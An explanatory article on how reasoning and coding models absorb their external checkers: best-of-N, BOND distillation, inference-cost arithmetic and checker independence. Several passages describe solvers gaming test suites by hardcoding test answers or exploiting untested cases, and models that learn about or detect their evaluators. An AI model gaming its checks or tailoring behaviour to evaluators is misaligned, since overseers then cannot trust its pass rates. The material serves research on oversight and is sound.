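# Training designs meant to stop a solver from absorbing its external checker

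## Solvers, checkers and the reasons for keeping them apart

Many AI systems pair a solver, a model that produces candidate answers, with an external checker that judges them. The checker, which many papers call a verifier, can be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person. Its verdict is the acceptance, rejection or score it gives a candidate, excluding any written comments. Computer scientists call this arrangement generate-and-test. It makes an unreliable solver useful, because bad candidates do little harm as long as the checker catches them.

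Training tends to weaken the separation between solver and checker. A solver that learns from the checker's verdicts needs the checker less and less, and a model that is right the first time uses less compute than one that makes many attempts and has each one checked. Whether developers can, or would want to, stop a solver from taking over its checker's work depends on exactly what the solver takes over.

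A simple case is a language model that writes Python programs and a test suite that runs them. A user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes one. The suite checks that the function returns 2 for the list 3, 1, 2 and 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4, and accepts the program if it passes every such test. The suite has no test for an empty list.

### How a solver learns from a checker

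A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns a prompt into text. Training adjusts these weights, and a frozen model is one whose weights are not updated. In training by reward, the model writes many programs, the test suite scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make programs like those that passed more probable. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards because the reward comes from an automatic correctness check.

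In best-of-N, the developer draws N programs for the same request and keeps the one the checker rates highest, without changing the solver's weights. If each attempt passes independently with probability p, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A solver that succeeds three times in ten therefore reaches 97% with ten attempts, provided the checker accepts only correct programs. Distillation trains one model to reproduce the outputs of another model, or of a procedure that uses more compute. If a developer distils the winners of best-of-ten back into the solver, its success rate on a single attempt moves closer to the rate that used to take ten.

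In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) describe the training of modern reasoning models as an attempt to shift the test half of generate-and-test into the generator. They compare this to compiling the verifier's signal into the model's parameters, and recall a dictum attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that intelligence is this very shift. Their example is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from 2025. The model attempted a large set of synthetic problems, rule-based checkers judged its final answers but not the working that came before them, and reinforcement learning updated its weights.

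### What a solver can absorb

Absorption means that the solver starts doing work in its own weights or context that the checker used to do. The term covers several changes in the solver that have little in common except that each can raise the pass rate.

One thing a solver can learn from its checker is the task's standard of correctness, which training is meant to teach. If the task is to write a program that computes a median, the solver learns what a median is, including that an even-length list takes the average of its two middle values. A solver that has learned this standard writes programs that also work on lists outside the test suite.

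The solver can also absorb the quirks and gaps of its particular checker. If no test ever passes an empty list, a program that crashes on one earns the same reward as a program that handles it, so training does not favour the careful version. If the suite compares results to two decimal places, an error in the third does not reduce the reward. In the extreme case, the solver writes programs that recognise the test inputs and return stored answers.

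A solver can also learn to estimate its own reliability from the checker's verdicts. Over thousands of verdicts, it might pass nearly every sorting task but only half of the tasks that involve time zones. A solver that has learned this pattern can work longer on dates or warn the user. The estimate can also support a decision to skip the check whenever a pass looks likely. Self-verification, in which the solver judges whether its own answers are correct, relies on this estimate.

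Displacement, in which people stop using the outside checker, is separate from absorption, and either can happen without the other. A team may keep running the suite on every program long after the solver has begun to pass almost every time, or may switch off a slow suite to save time while the solver is still poor. The worry is that absorption will make the suite look redundant and someone will remove it for that reason. How much they lose depends on what the solver absorbed. A 99% pass rate is good news if the solver has learned about medians but almost meaningless if it has learned about the suite, and the team can't tell which from the pass rate alone.

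### Errors that do not coincide

The most familiar reason for using an external checker is that it should make different mistakes from the solver. Suppose that 80% of the solver's programs are correct and that the checker accepts all of these. If it also accepts 10% of the wrong ones, an accepted program is correct with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 98%. If it accepts 71% of the wrong ones, the probability falls to about 85%, only slightly better than the 80% without a checker. The relevant acceptance rate is the one for the wrong programs that this particular solver writes.

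In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. General leniency does not fully explain this. The models also judged one another's wrong answers, with the source hidden. After adjustment for each judge's leniency and the plausibility of each model's errors, the odds of acceptance were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher for a model's own errors. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, since in 79% of cases the new answer repeated the old error or was compatible with it.

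Language models also catch fewer faults when they write tests after seeing the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five language models, discarded those whose faults were easy to expose, and asked the models to write tests. A fault counted as detected if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Tests written from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the models saw the faulty code. Giving the models the task description along with the code made almost no difference. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning did not close the gap. Neither the number of tests nor the share of code they exercised explained it, so the likely cause is the expected results written into the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance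 Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measures individual tests instead, and reports that about 3% of those written from buggy code failed on the bug and passed on the repaired version.

The solver and checker may not need to be different models. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, the better condition used the same model in a fresh session, so the improvement came from withholding the code. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns checking on long tasks, a checker with identical weights can still catch errors because it can compare several attempts, examine the points where they disagree, and spend all its effort on one claim. Jin and colleagues used a similar approach with partial success. Their procedure turns the disagreement between two answers into a narrow question about the image, which a fresh copy of the model answers without seeing either candidate. This reduced false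 acceptance by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best comparable method.

A second model is not necessarily independent of the solver it checks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the mistakes of different language models overlap more as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Independence seems to be a matter of degree, and developers have to measure it for the particular solver and checker they use.

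### A check that others can inspect

A colleague who distrusts a test suite can open the file, notice that nothing covers the empty list, add a test and rerun every program the solver has ever written. A standard the solver has absorbed can't be read or edited this way, because it is spread over the model's weights. The solver's written reasoning is a poor substitute. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that such text describes how the model reached its answer.

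An earlier position paper, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), separated two properties of a solver-checker pair. The pair is sound if every answer it outputs is correct, which depends on the external critics. It is complete if it finds a correct answer whenever one exists, which depends on the solver's ability to propose one. The paper's pessimism about how well language models can plan is now outdated (its best model produced workable plans about 12% of the time), but the division of labour does not depend on it. A stronger solver lets the pair solve more problems, and the guarantee on each accepted plan still comes from the critic. That guarantee covers only what the critic checks. A proof checker comes close to the ideal, while a typical test suite will accept a function that crashes on an empty list.

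### A solver ignorant of itself and its evaluators

The remaining reason is less familiar and more contested. Its proponents argue that a solver is safer, and evidence about it more trustworthy, if the solver learns little about the people and procedures that judge it or about its own place in the world.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue for this separation when the checkers are human judges. They imagine an AI system that designs the mass transit of a new city. Its developers test it on invented city data, and the designs look good. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approval after a limited look. A system that models the approval procedure well can satisfy it in exactly the cases where the procedure differs from what people want. A design that looks good is therefore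 more likely to be good if the system's knowledge is mostly about transit than if much of it is about the judges. In their terms, modelling the judges raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student who revises from past papers instead of the material, so that the score becomes a weaker measure of how well the student knows the subject as it rises.

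Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system's ignorance does not remove the problem. Developers who reject flawed designs and rebuild the system until one passes are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection to be weaker than optimization inside the system because it happens less often. The test suite raises the same problem, since a developer may keep the one version in twenty that passes most often, even if that solver never received a verdict.

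The main objection to keeping a solver ignorant of its evaluators is that this rules out a useful kind of evaluation. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, raised it after a conversation with Garrabrant that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah argued that overseeing how a system reasons, as well as what it produces, might add a great deal of safety, but that the system would likely learn about its overseers in order to satisfy them. He also doubted that there was a plausible path to success with very little modelling of humans. Kumar and Garrabrant had themselves noted that it is hard to specify useful tasks without reference to people, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. The objection seems weaker for a test suite, which checks only results, than for a reviewer who grades the solver's working line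 by line.

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposed a predictive system with no concept of itself. Its model of the world would give no special status to the system, its parts or its consequences. It might learn from news stories that an AI project is running on a certain supercomputer in Mexico without identifying that project as itself. Its operators would ask for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer, and would then try the cure themselves. The safety argument is that manipulation and deliberate self-preservation require a system to connect its own outputs with their effects, and this system could not use that connection in planning. Byrnes accepted that the design looked incompatible with reinforcement learning and needed a person to act on its answers.

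A commenter on the post agreed that such a system would probably be safe but said nobody knew how to build one. A predictor that affects the world predicts better if it takes its own influence into account, so training for accuracy may well produce the self-knowledge that the design is meant to prevent. Byrnes called the post brainstorming and withdrew one of its examples. Another reply argued that selection can produce self-preserving behaviour without self-knowledge, as evolution did. If operators shut down some oracles and keep others, the survivors will tend to be those whose answers happened to favour survival. Reward training selects behaviour in a similar way, so it can train a solver to exploit gaps in a test suite even if the solver has no concept of a test suite.

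Later work states more precisely what the solver would have to lack. *Taken out of context* (2023) defines a model's situational awareness as detailed knowledge of how models like itself are built and tested, an ability to recognise the current stage of that process, and knowledge that all this applies to itself. Without that last part, a model could have all the facts needed to score well on a safety evaluation and never use them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design called Scientist AI, which was to have no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals.

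The newest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), drops the demand for ignorance and allows the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers. It forbids any training signal that depends on those effects. Training uses a fixed body of data, and any weighing of consequences happens in explicit, audited code outside the predictor. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the factor by which training can enlarge that share. The theorem does not establish that either number is small. They argue for this separately, reasoning that C is small because no signal rewards harmful effects. Developers can probably audit a training pipeline for feedback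 more easily than they can audit weights for self-knowledge, which makes this condition more practical than Byrnes's. It is also strict enough to exclude a solver rewarded for passing tests on its own programs, because each update depends on what happened to the solver's own output. Developers also no longer get ignorance by default. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it.

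### Five designs

Developers who want to keep the checker's work outside the solver have five main designs, which they can combine. They can freeze the solver, so that no verdict changes its weights. They can keep training it but withhold the checker's verdicts from the training and use them only to accept or reject finished answers. They can use short-horizon or step-level rewards, which reward each step for its immediate merit, so that later rewards do not influence it. They can limit the feedback bandwidth by capping the number of bits about the checker's judgments that can reach the solver. And they can give the solver and checker separate weights, so that updating one does not change the other.

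## Why cheaper inference favours a solver that checks itself

A developer who adopts any of these designs gives up some of the money that training could save. Inference is the computation a model performs each time someone uses it, so the developer pays for it on every request. If the solver is trained to produce the winning candidate straight away, the developer pays for the search only once, during training, and the solver's weights replace it on later requests. Dai and Du (2026) call this amortization in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*.

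### When training pays for itself

Suppose a developer draws N candidates for each request, and each candidate costs g to generate and v to check. A request then costs N(g + v). The developer could instead spend a sum T on training the solver until a single unchecked attempt, at cost g′, is as good as the best of N. Over Q requests, training is the cheaper option if

Q[N(g + v) − g′] > T.

Let one attempt by the original solver cost one unit, so that g = 1. If a check costs half as much (v = 0.5) and the developer draws eight candidates, each request costs 8 × 1.5 = 12 units. If the trained solver writes slightly longer answers, so that g′ = 1.2, training saves 12 − 1.2 = 10.8 units per request. If training costs 10 million units, it recovers that cost after 10,000,000 / 10.8 requests, or about 926,000. A service that handles 100,000 requests a day would reach that number in under ten days.

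The result depends on how the developer searches. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the developer can stop at the first accepted candidate instead of drawing all eight. As Dai and Du note, the expected number of attempts is then one divided by the solver's pass rate. A solver that passes three times in ten needs 3.3 attempts on average, which cost 5 units including checks. Training then saves only 3.8 units per request and takes about 2.6 million requests to recover its cost. The result also depends on g′, the cost of the trained solver's answers. If the solver reaches the right answer only by reasoning at length, g′ might be 6 instead of 1.2, and much of the search will have moved into the solver's text. Training in self-verification can also lower g′ by shortening the reasoning.

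Q counts only the requests that arrive before the standard of correctness changes. Dai and Du describe this as the main trade-off between training and search: a developer who searches at each request can switch to a new checker without retraining the solver. If someone adds a test for the empty list to the suite from the median example, a developer who searches can use it on the next request, while one who trained the solver on the old suite and discarded the checker has to train again. If the rules change every month and the service handles 500,000 requests a month, a 10-million-unit training run never saves as many units as it uses, unless updating the solver takes far fewer units than the original training.

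### The price of a last check

After training the solver to replace the search, the developer can still have the checker judge the solver's one answer before anyone uses it. This takes 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 units per request, compared with 12 for the full search, so the developer keeps 10.3 of the 10.8 units saved, or about 95%. The break-even point moves from 926,000 requests to about 971,000. If the checker rejects one answer in ten and the solver tries again each time, the average rises to 1.9 units per request and the developer still keeps 94% of the saving.

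This doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. Keeping the last check gives up a share v / [N(g + v) − g′] of the saving, which is less than 1/N whenever one attempt by the trained solver costs less than N attempts by the old one. With eight candidates, the developer then gives up less than an eighth of the saving, however expensive the checker is. Cost is therefore a strong reason to stop searching but not to drop the last check.

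After training, the developer has already spent T and no longer compares the bill with 12 units. The bill is now 1.7 units, and the check accounts for 29% of it. With an expensive checker, at v = 5, the check would account for 81% of a bill of 6.2 units. Someone looking for savings will notice the check.

The value of keeping the check then depends on the errors it catches. Suppose a share e of the solver's answers are wrong, the checker catches a share c of those, and each wrong answer that gets through causes a loss of L. The check is worth running if e × c × L is greater than v. If one answer in a hundred is wrong and the checker catches nine-tenths of the errors, the loss per error has to exceed about 56 units to justify a check with v = 0.5. If training reduces errors to one in a thousand, that threshold rises to about 556 units.

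Training probably lowers c as well. A solver that learns from a checker's verdicts mostly loses the errors that the checker can detect, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones the checker accepts, like the crash on an empty list that the median test suite never catches. The developer would see a check that takes up 29% of the bill and almost never rejects anything. Removing it might be the right decision on cost if the suite has nothing left to catch, but the money would be better spent on a checker that the solver has not trained against.

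### How BOND distils best-of-N

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) presents best-of-N distillation, a method designed to avoid the computation that repeated search requires. It trains the solver to write each answer about as often as best-of-N would return it. The checker is a reward model, which is trained to score text the way people would.

The first step is to work out which answers best-of-N would return, and how often. An answer wins if it is one of the N draws and the other N − 1 all score lower. If ties are negligible, the probability that best-of-N returns the answer y is

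N × π(y) × F(y)^(N − 1),

where π(y) is the probability that the original solver writes y, and F(y) is the share of the solver's answers to the same prompt that score no higher than y. With N = 8, an answer that beats 90% of the others becomes 8 × 0.9^7, or about 3.8, times as likely as before. An answer of middling quality becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Where the same answer can come up more than once, a correction factor between 1 and N takes the place of the leading N.

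Next, the developer has to estimate F. In BOND, the original solver writes a batch of answers to the same prompt, and the estimate of F(y) is the share of them that score no higher than y. Sessa and colleagues found that 16 samples per prompt were enough in their experiments on summarizing news articles. The estimate uses only the ranking of the answers, so it doesn't matter whether the reward model scores them from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

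Training then moves the solver towards the best-of-N distribution. Minimizing one measure of the remaining gap amounts to ordinary imitation of the best-of-N winners, which encourages the solver to cover every kind of answer that might win, including some it reproduces badly. Minimizing a second measure amounts to reinforcement learning, in which the solver writes its own answers and receives a reward according to their rank, with a penalty for moving too far from the original solver. This tends to concentrate the solver on a few good answers and reduce variety. BOND minimizes a weighted sum of the two measures, known as the Jeffreys divergence. In the summarization experiments, with N = 8 and equal weights, training reduced both measures.

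The last step removes the need for a large N. Picking the better of two answers from a solver that already matches best-of-two is equivalent to picking the best of four from the original. BOND therefore distils a small best-of-N into the solver, then repeats the process from the improved solver. Five perfect rounds of best-of-two would match best-of-32 without drawing 32 candidates for a prompt. Sessa and colleagues applied a practical version to Google's Gemma models and reported better results than with other reinforcement learning methods.

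BOND moves the reward model's preferences and mistakes into the solver. Sessa and colleagues acknowledge that too large an N eventually makes the solver exploit the reward model instead of improving, though they conjecture that using ranks makes this less severe. A final check is also harder to justify with a reward model than with a test suite, because a reward model is mainly useful for comparing answers, and a single answer leaves it nothing to compare. The developer would have to set a pass mark, which BOND doesn't need or provide.

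### Training a solver for use with a checker

Training can also prepare a solver for search. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, trained the solver to do well when best-of-N is used. Ordinary training rewards each answer separately, so it favours the answer most likely to be right. If a checker picks from 32 answers, only one has to be right, so the solver can try different approaches.

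One version of their method, for checkers that give a plain pass or fail, shows how this changes the incentive. The solver learns only from its correct answers, and each one counts in proportion to

N × p^(N − 1) × (1 − p) / (1 − p^N),

where p is the solver's failure rate on that problem. With N = 32, a correct answer to a problem that the solver fails 95% of the time has a weight of about 0.4. For a problem that it fails half the time, the weight is less than a hundred-millionth. Thirty-two attempts at the second problem will almost certainly include a success, so there is nothing to gain from making each attempt more reliable. Reinforcement learning on single answers would keep improving the solver on that problem until it rarely needed a second attempt.

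Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a version of Gemma with two billion parameters. On a set of programming problems, their training raised the share with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. On competition mathematics, the same measure with 32 attempts rose from 60% to 67%. These figures assume a perfect checker. When a learned checker chose among 32 answers to the mathematics problems, training raised accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. That version was trained with the same checker, and versions trained on the true answers did substantially worse on this test, so a developer who later replaces the checker may lose part of the gain.

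The solver's accuracy with a single attempt still rose from 22% to 26%, so the learned checker and the 31 extra attempts added about five points both before and after training. A developer could now drop the checker, use a single attempt, and come within a point of what the untrained solver achieved with 32. Someone who mainly wants cheap inference would probably do that, because keeping the search costs N(g + v) on every request. This kind of training makes the search more accurate but no cheaper.

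### Measured costs on software tasks

In the figures so far, each attempt is a single answer. A coding agent, a model that works through a task by reading files, editing them and running commands, may take dozens of steps, and at each step it has to process everything it has already done. Extra attempts are therefore expensive. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of several kinds of checking on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as solvers. The table gives the share of issues solved and the cost relative to the same agent without a checker.

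| Method of checking | MiniMax: solved | MiniMax: cost | DeepSeek: solved | DeepSeek: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Solver judges three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Perfect choice among three complete runs | 82.2% | 3.00 | 80.6% | 3.00 |
| Solver compares three actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Small model compares three actions at every step | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
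| Small trained model compares actions at selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

Judging complete runs multiplied the cost by 3.5 for MiniMax, for a gain of 0.4 percentage points, and by 4.2 for DeepSeek, for a gain of 1.7 points. The runs themselves accounted for 3 of the 3.5 units of cost and 3 of the 4.2. In the break-even formula, g is 1 and v is only about 0.17 for MiniMax and 0.4 for DeepSeek. The return was poor mostly because good solutions were often available and the judge failed to pick them. A perfect choice among the same number of runs would have gained 6.7 points for MiniMax and 8 for DeepSeek.

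For MiniMax, each additional issue solved cost as much as about 660 ordinary attempts, and for DeepSeek about 190. At these prices, a developer might well drop the judge without training the solver at all, in which case the judge would be displaced without being absorbed into the solver.

Zou and colleagues' own method is much cheaper. A small trained checker with four billion parameters scores each action that the agent proposes. If the score falls below a threshold, which happened at fewer than 4% of steps, the agent proposes alternatives and the checker picks one. The method gained 1.7 points with both MiniMax and DeepSeek and raised their costs by 9% and 13% respectively, so each additional issue solved cost as much as five to eight ordinary attempts. These figures count the checker as free because it runs locally, so the true cost is somewhat higher. The gains are not much larger than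 the variation between runs, which was about 1.4 points for the unchecked MiniMax agent, so the differences in accuracy are far less certain than the differences in cost.

Checking can in principle recover its cost by stopping an agent from wasting steps. Zou and colleagues calculated that if the solver checks its own actions at every step, runs have to become 66% shorter to cover the cost. Even with a free checker, they have to become 42% shorter, because the agent still has to write the alternatives. The largest reductions they observed were 17% for MiniMax and 19% for DeepSeek. If the agent checks only one step in twenty, the required reduction falls to 9%, or 3% with a free checker.

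The timing of the checks also matters. In a preliminary experiment with MiniMax, the solver compared five possible actions only in the closing phase of each task, about 4% of the steps, and solved 76.6% of the issues at 1.29 times the basic cost. Comparing actions at every step solved 76.0% at 2.32 times the cost, and comparing them at every fifth step solved 75.0% at 1.39 times. Each figure comes from a single run through the benchmark, so the ranking is tentative, but it suggests that comparing actions only near the end costs much less than doing so at every step and need not be less effective.

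In another version of the same experiment, the solver knew that a checker would choose among its proposals and had instructions to vary them. Its success rate fell to about 70%. Zou and colleagues suggest that having to produce alternatives disrupted the solver's normal way of exploring and repairing the code. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a solver about its checker will help the two work together.

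### Making the checker cheaper instead

If checking is expensive, a developer can compress the checker and leave the solver alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Weaver, a system that combines 33 imperfect checkers, some reward models and others language models acting as judges. Weaver estimates how reliable each checker is, mostly from the pattern of agreement among them, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. The solver, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote 100 answers to each question, and Weaver chose one. The chosen answer was correct 87.7% of the time, averaged over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, compared with 68.4% for the solver's first answer. A perfect checker would have reached 91.9%.

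Running that many models on 100 answers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a separate model with only 400 million parameters to predict the ensemble's combined score. It kept 98.2% of the ensemble's performance and cut the computation used for checking by 99.97%. Total computation fell by less, because the solver still had to write 100 answers. On a set of difficult science questions, generating and checking the answers took 35.35 exaFLOPs (billion billion arithmetic operations) per question with the full ensemble and 1.01 with the small model, a reduction of about 97%. Checking with the small model added only 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the answers.

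This is amortization too, but the work moved from a group of large checkers into a small one, and the solver's weights did not change. Saving money on checking therefore doesn't have to mean that the solver absorbs its checker. A nearly free checker also removes the financial reason to skip a last check, but training the solver can still save money because writing eight answers costs more than writing one. In the example with eight candidates, if v falls to zero, training still saves 6.8 units per request and pays for itself after about 1.5 million requests.

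A compressed checker's quality depends on its training. The small Weaver model was trained on 80% of the questions in a set and tested on the remaining 20%, so the result shows only that it can handle more questions of the same kind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe it as a task-specific checker. If users started asking about something new, a developer would have to run the compute-intensive ensemble again to produce new training data.

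Another way to save is to use the costly checker less often. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, put two small models in front of a costly checker that they treat as always right. Their algorithm picks one of the small models to score each answer. The system accepts the answer if the score is clearly high, rejects it if the score is clearly low, and calls the costly checker if the score is in between. It also calls the costly checker on a random sample of the confident cases, since otherwise it would never detect that a small model had started to accept wrong answers.

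In tests on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, the system called the costly checker for 15% to 25% of answers, and checking cost 26% to 37% as much in total as using the costly checker on every answer. If the last check in the worked example became cheaper by the same proportion, the developer would keep more than 98% of the saving from training instead of 95%. The cheaper checking reduced reliability, however. Hajihashemi and Shen allowed the system to accept up to 20% of the wrong answers, and it accepted between 14% and 20%. On two of the four datasets, the costly checker was a simple program, but they assigned it the same cost as a large language model, so part of the saving is hypothetical.

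### Checks that other people need

The people who most need the check are often outsiders with no reason to trust the solver, though the discussion so far has treated it as something the developer pays for to improve the product. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. No mathematician could read it all, and Claude's record on other problems would not have settled whether this proof was right.

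The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day and explained why outsiders could rely on it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that the proved theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already examined the wording. Lean's own checker had accepted the proof, as had several others written by different people in different programming languages.

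The final check took little time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logs checks run at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors, and an independent checker accepted the complete export in less than 28 minutes. People responded to a result of this importance by adding more checkers. Volunteers bore much of the cost, so the developer of the solver did not have to pay for every check. A more accurate solver would not have made the volunteers' work redundant, because readers wanted grounds for belief that did not depend on the solver.

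For these reasons, a proof checker's place at the end of the process seems secure, but the solver can still absorb much of the checker's standard. A checker that is fast, exact and hard to fool is also an excellent source of training rewards. A developer can train a solver on millions of results from Lean until nearly every proof it writes is right the first time, and still check each finished proof with Lean.

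### Predicting test results instead of running tests

Proof checking is unusually convenient because everything the checker needs is in the file. Checking a program by running it is often harder, because someone has to write the tests, install the right versions of other software and build an environment where the program can run safely. Over millions of attempts, this work gives developers a reason to replace even an exact checker with a model that predicts its verdict.

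In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) study models that learn from the results of past executions to score new programs without running them. These models avoid the expense of running code and setting up environments, and they don't need new tests for each task. Developers can use them to choose among candidate programs or to supply rewards while training a solver. Most existing ones are fairly simple models that output a score, and *Aletheia* cites evidence that they are brittle. Their predictions can shift after changes that leave a program's behaviour intact or changes designed to deceive them.

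To find out which kinds of training produce better substitutes, Venkatkrishna and colleagues collected 4,903 competitive programming problems and had language models write solutions in Python, C++ and Java. They ran the solutions against tests and assembled lists of two to five programs. Exactly one program in each list was fully correct, and the substitute had to identify it. They made the task harder by using stronger models to write the programs, by including wrong programs that passed at least 70% of the tests, and by altering programs to mislead the substitute.

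Cost also affected the choice of training method. At 14 billion parameters, a substitute trained on a fixed set of examples was competitive with one trained by full reinforcement learning and cost 5.2 times less to train. Reinforcement learning was worth the extra cost only for developers who needed the best possible performance on programs that came from stronger solvers or were deliberately misleading. A substitute faces both kinds of program when it supplies the rewards for training a solver, because the solver gets stronger and can exploit any scoring error.

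A learned substitute is still a checker outside the solver, but it lacks the test suite's main advantage, which is that running a program settles whether it returns 2.5 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A model that predicts the result can be wrong, and its errors may overlap with the solver's. The developer could limit the damage by using predictions during the search and running the real tests once, on the winning program. With eight candidates, the developer would then set up and run one program instead of eight.

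## How checking moves into the solver, and how to measure it

A solver can absorb much of the checker's work even if the developer keeps every verdict out of the reward. Information about what the checker accepts can reach the solver by at least six routes, and training by reward is only one of them.

### Six routes from checker to solver

Training by reward is the most direct route: it makes median functions like those that passed the suite more probable.

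Developers can also use the verdicts to choose training data, by keeping only the programs that passed and training the solver to imitate them. The training code contains no reward, but the suite still determines which programs the solver imitates. These can include functions that crash on an empty list if the suite doesn't test that case.

Kambhampati and colleagues treat reward and selection as versions of the same procedure. In their account, post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on text) runs the search that developers could run at the time of use, but does so in advance on synthetic problems, and updates the weights using the attempts that end in a verified solution. Some developers keep only attempts in which a human labeller approved every step, while others check only the final answer. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite an argument that the reinforcement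 learning behind DeepSeek R1 closely resembles ordinary imitation training. If that is right, a developer who stops using rewards but still trains on filtered programs has changed little.

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, but a test suite usually also prints a report that can carry far more. The report might show that a median function returned 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 when the suite expected 2.5. If developers put such reports into the training text, the solver can learn the rule for even-length lists, but it can also learn the test inputs and the stored answers.

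The same report can also affect the solver without any training. A coding agent might read it, repair the function and save a note to average the two middle values, then follow that note on the next request. If the report stays only in the conversation, it stops affecting the agent when the conversation ends. But a memory file that the agent reads before every task can keep accumulating notes on what the test suite tends to check, until the developer deletes it.

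A successor model can inherit what an earlier solver's checker accepted, even if the developer froze that solver. If the developer stores the programs that pass the checker's test suite and trains the next model on them, the suite has filtered that model's training data, whether or not anyone planned it. The stored programs can include exploits. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites a test environment in which contaminated distillation data led the model trained on it to cheat.

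The remaining route is the developers' choice of which version to ship. A team that ships whichever of its twenty versions passes most often also selects for versions that benefit from gaps in the test suite. Zhang also cites an audit of 134 public model submissions, which found inflated pass rates on tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. The audit can't establish that developers' choices caused the inflation, but repeated selection by score would produce the same pattern.

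| Route | In the median example | Design meant to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as reward | Programs that pass become more probable | Frozen solver or withheld verdicts; short-horizon rewards close part of it |
| Verdicts select training data | The solver imitates only programs that passed | Frozen solver or withheld verdicts |
| Written feedback in training | The solver trains on reports that contain expected results | Frozen solver or limited feedback bandwidth |
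| Feedback in context or memory | The agent saves a note about even-length lists | Limited feedback bandwidth |
| Successor trained on checked outputs | Accepted programs enter the next model's data | Withheld verdicts, if the rule also covers successors |
| Developers choose by score | The version that passes most often ships | Limited feedback bandwidth, if the limit also covers developers |

The table omits separate weights for the solver and checker because they address a different leak. If one model does both jobs, training it to judge programs also changes how it writes them.

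### What a reward transmits

Most of the training experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same request. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simplified form of its update, without the rule that limits how far one update can go. For a group of G programs, the update is the average over the group of

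∇log π(yᵢ) × (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where yᵢ is one of the programs, π(yᵢ) is the probability that the solver writes it, and Rᵢ is its reward. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group are μ and σ. The term ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that program more probable. It depends on the solver and the program, and the checker contributes only the number Rᵢ.

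Suppose the solver writes eight median functions and three of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing program gets a weight of 1.29 and each failing one a weight of −0.77. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the solver learns nothing from the group.

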